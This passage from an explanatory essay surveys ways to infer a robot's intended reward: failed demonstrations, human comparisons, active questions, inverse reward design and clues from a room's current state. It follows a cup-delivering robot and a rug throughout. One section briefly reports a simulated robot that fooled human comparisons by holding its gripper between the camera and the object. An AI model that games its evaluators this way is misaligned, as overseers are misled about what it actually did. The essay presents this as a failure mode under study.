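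w_k = (policy's average − failures' average)/λ,

where λ controls how much the failures matter. Suppose the robot's current policy spends no steps on the rug, the failed runs average two, and λ is 1. The rug then gets a weight of −2, a penalty that the recordings from the left end of the counter gave no reason to include. If the failed runs delivered the cup as often as the policy does, delivery gets no penalty. The program starts with a large λ, which makes it almost ignore the failures at first, and lowers it gradually to keep training stable.

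Shiarlis and colleagues tested whether learning from failures helps a robot approach one person without getting in another's way. An expert drove 47 good runs. For safety, the researchers produced 59 bad runs in a simulator, deliberately running into people, following them or standing next to them. They had no true reward to judge the results by, so they learned one reward from the good runs and another from the bad ones, treated both as the truth, and used them to generate new demonstrations. Learning from failures as well as successes did substantially better than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on the good reward and about the same on the bad one, so imitating good behaviour had been enough to avoid the bad behaviour in this test.

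Somebody still has to list the rug as a feature and think of staging a run across it for the method to work. Shiarlis and colleagues also point out that a failed run doesn't show whether the whole run was bad or only one feature of it. The owner could make this clearer by recording two deliveries that differ only in whether the robot crosses the rug.

Most robot datasets contain few failures. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey, finds that researchers often discard failed runs or label them only coarsely, although the causes range from misjudged positions to excessive force. Some recent methods use failed runs. *Failing Forward* (2026) trains one part of a model on failures and steers the robot away from the actions that part suggests, which improved success on a range of tasks. *RedFlow* (2026) notes that ranking successes above failures doesn't show which actions to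 change. It therefore searches the recordings for a similar situation where the robot did better, and uses that action as a correction without asking a person.

These methods address failure at the task. A robot that crosses the rug and delivers the cup has succeeded, unless someone defines success to include staying off the rug. A program that looked for better actions among the successful attempts might even learn to replace a slow detour around the rug with the crossing.

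### Comparisons and questions

It is often easier to say which of two attempts is better than to decide whether either is acceptable. In the usual model, a person prefers attempt A to attempt B with probability

e^{R(A)} / (e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}),

and the program looks for a reward R that fits the person's answers. If going round the rug is worth two points more than crossing it, the owner will choose the detour 88 per cent of the time.

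Comparisons can cover behaviour that nobody would demonstrate. The program could show the owner two simulated deliveries, one across the rug and one behind the sofa, and learn from the owner's choice that the sofa route is better. But a comparison doesn't show whether either option is permitted. The owner would choose the rug over the staircase, although both are forbidden. The reason for a choice can also be unclear. *Learning from Failures* (2025), which studies rewards for language models, observes that methods based on comparisons inherit the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning. If the sofa route is always slower in the pairs the owner sees, the program may conclude that the owner likes slow deliveries.

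A robot can also win comparisons by appearing to perform better than it does. The simulated robot that held its gripper between the camera and the object was learning from people's choices between video clips. Likewise, an owner who sees only the table will honestly prefer the delivery that crossed the rug, because it arrives sooner.

Well-chosen questions can resolve ambiguity that demonstrations cannot. In Chou, Berenson and Ozay's grid experiment, no further task could distinguish the last three possible maps, where only the first of two cells is forbidden, only the second is, or both are. A program that can ask questions would first ask whether the first cell is forbidden. If it isn't, the second must be. If it is, the program would also need to ask about the second. When the three maps are equally likely, this takes 1.67 questions on average, and the robot doesn't have to enter either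 cell.

At best, each yes-or-no answer eliminates half of the remaining possibilities, so ten well-chosen questions could pick out one rule from about a thousand. But the program can only choose among the rules on its list. If those rules only mark areas of floor as off limits, it will never ask whether the robot may cross the rug with clean wheels.

### A written reward as evidence

Designers can also get more from evidence they already have. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a reward that somebody has written as evidence of what they want, instead of as its definition. They assume that the designer had certain settings in mind and chose a reward that works well there. The probability of writing reward w̃ when the true reward is w* is then proportional to

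exp(β × E[true reward earned by following w̃ in those settings]),

where β is larger for a more skilled designer. Suppose the cup robot's owner gives points for delivery and subtracts some for distance, while thinking of a room with no rug. Any penalty on the rug would have produced the same behaviour in that room, so the written reward is no evidence about it. If the owner had tested the reward in a room where the robot crossed a rug, its lack of a penalty would suggest that crossing was acceptable.

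The robot then has many possible rewards and must choose a route. Suppose each step on the rug might be worth −5, 0 or +5 points, with equal probability. The average is zero, so a robot that maximises the average reward takes the short cut across the rug. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst of the possible rewards, so it goes round the rug.

They tested this on small maps. The designer's map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, but the robot's map also had 5 per cent lava, which the written reward did not cover. The cautious robot reliably avoided the lava when it had a separate input for each kind of terrain, and also avoided it when given only raw measurements with no label for lava. Both the cautious robot and one that followed the reward literally did worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into dirt, grass and target, because the classifier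 could mistake lava for the target. In another test, two sensors gave matching readings in training but conflicting ones on the new terrain. The literal robot went to squares that only one sensor identified as the target, while the cautious one went to squares that both did.

The method handles rules the designer forgot because the situation never came up, but it is close to treating everything unseen as forbidden. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava, and the cup robot would also avoid the floor behind the sofa. They expect follow-up questions to the designer to be necessary. The approach also fails if the true reward isn't among those the program considers. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the program can consider a wider range of true rewards than the designer could choose from when writing a reward.

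### What people have left intact

The state of a room is also evidence of what people want, because they have usually been living in it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, give the example of an unbroken vase in the middle of a room. If the person who lives there didn't care about vases, she would probably have knocked it over by now. Their program accounts for the ways she could have acted in the past and finds the reward that makes the room's present state most likely.

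They compared it with three other methods in small simulated worlds. Relative reachability, the third method in the table, penalises the robot for making states harder to reach. The table shows whether each robot did what its designers wanted:

| Method | Vase | Toy train | Apples | Batteries, easy | Batteries, hard | Distant vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the written reward | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
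| Penalise any change | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Infer from the room | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The robot that avoided change broke the moving toy train to stop its position from changing. In the hard battery test, the train needed a new battery to keep running, but the written reward didn't include the train. The two methods that penalise side effects discouraged the robot from using the battery. The program that analysed the room inferred that the person wanted the train to run, because one battery was already gone and the train was still running.

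The program failed on the distant vase because the person's shortest path went nowhere near it. The intact vase was therefore no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it on the way to a different goal. The recordings from the left end of the counter have the same gap. When the program wasn't given her starting point, it included routes that would have taken her past the vase, and the robot avoided it.

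A spotless pale rug in a busy house would suggest that people keep dirty shoes off it, and the evidence is stronger the longer they have lived there. But if walking on the rug leaves no mark, as with the carpets in Shah and colleagues' first example, the room looks the same whether or not anyone cares about keeping off it. A clean rug is also weak evidence of who has walked on it if the owner vacuums every evening.

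The program also needs to know how each action changes the room and which features might matter, and it has to list every possible state. Shah and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic for now. Combining what the program infers with the task is also difficult, because people's past behaviour usually favours leaving things as they are, while a task requires changing something. The researchers set the balance between the two by hand, and suggest that a robot could instead tell the person about the conflict and ask what to do.
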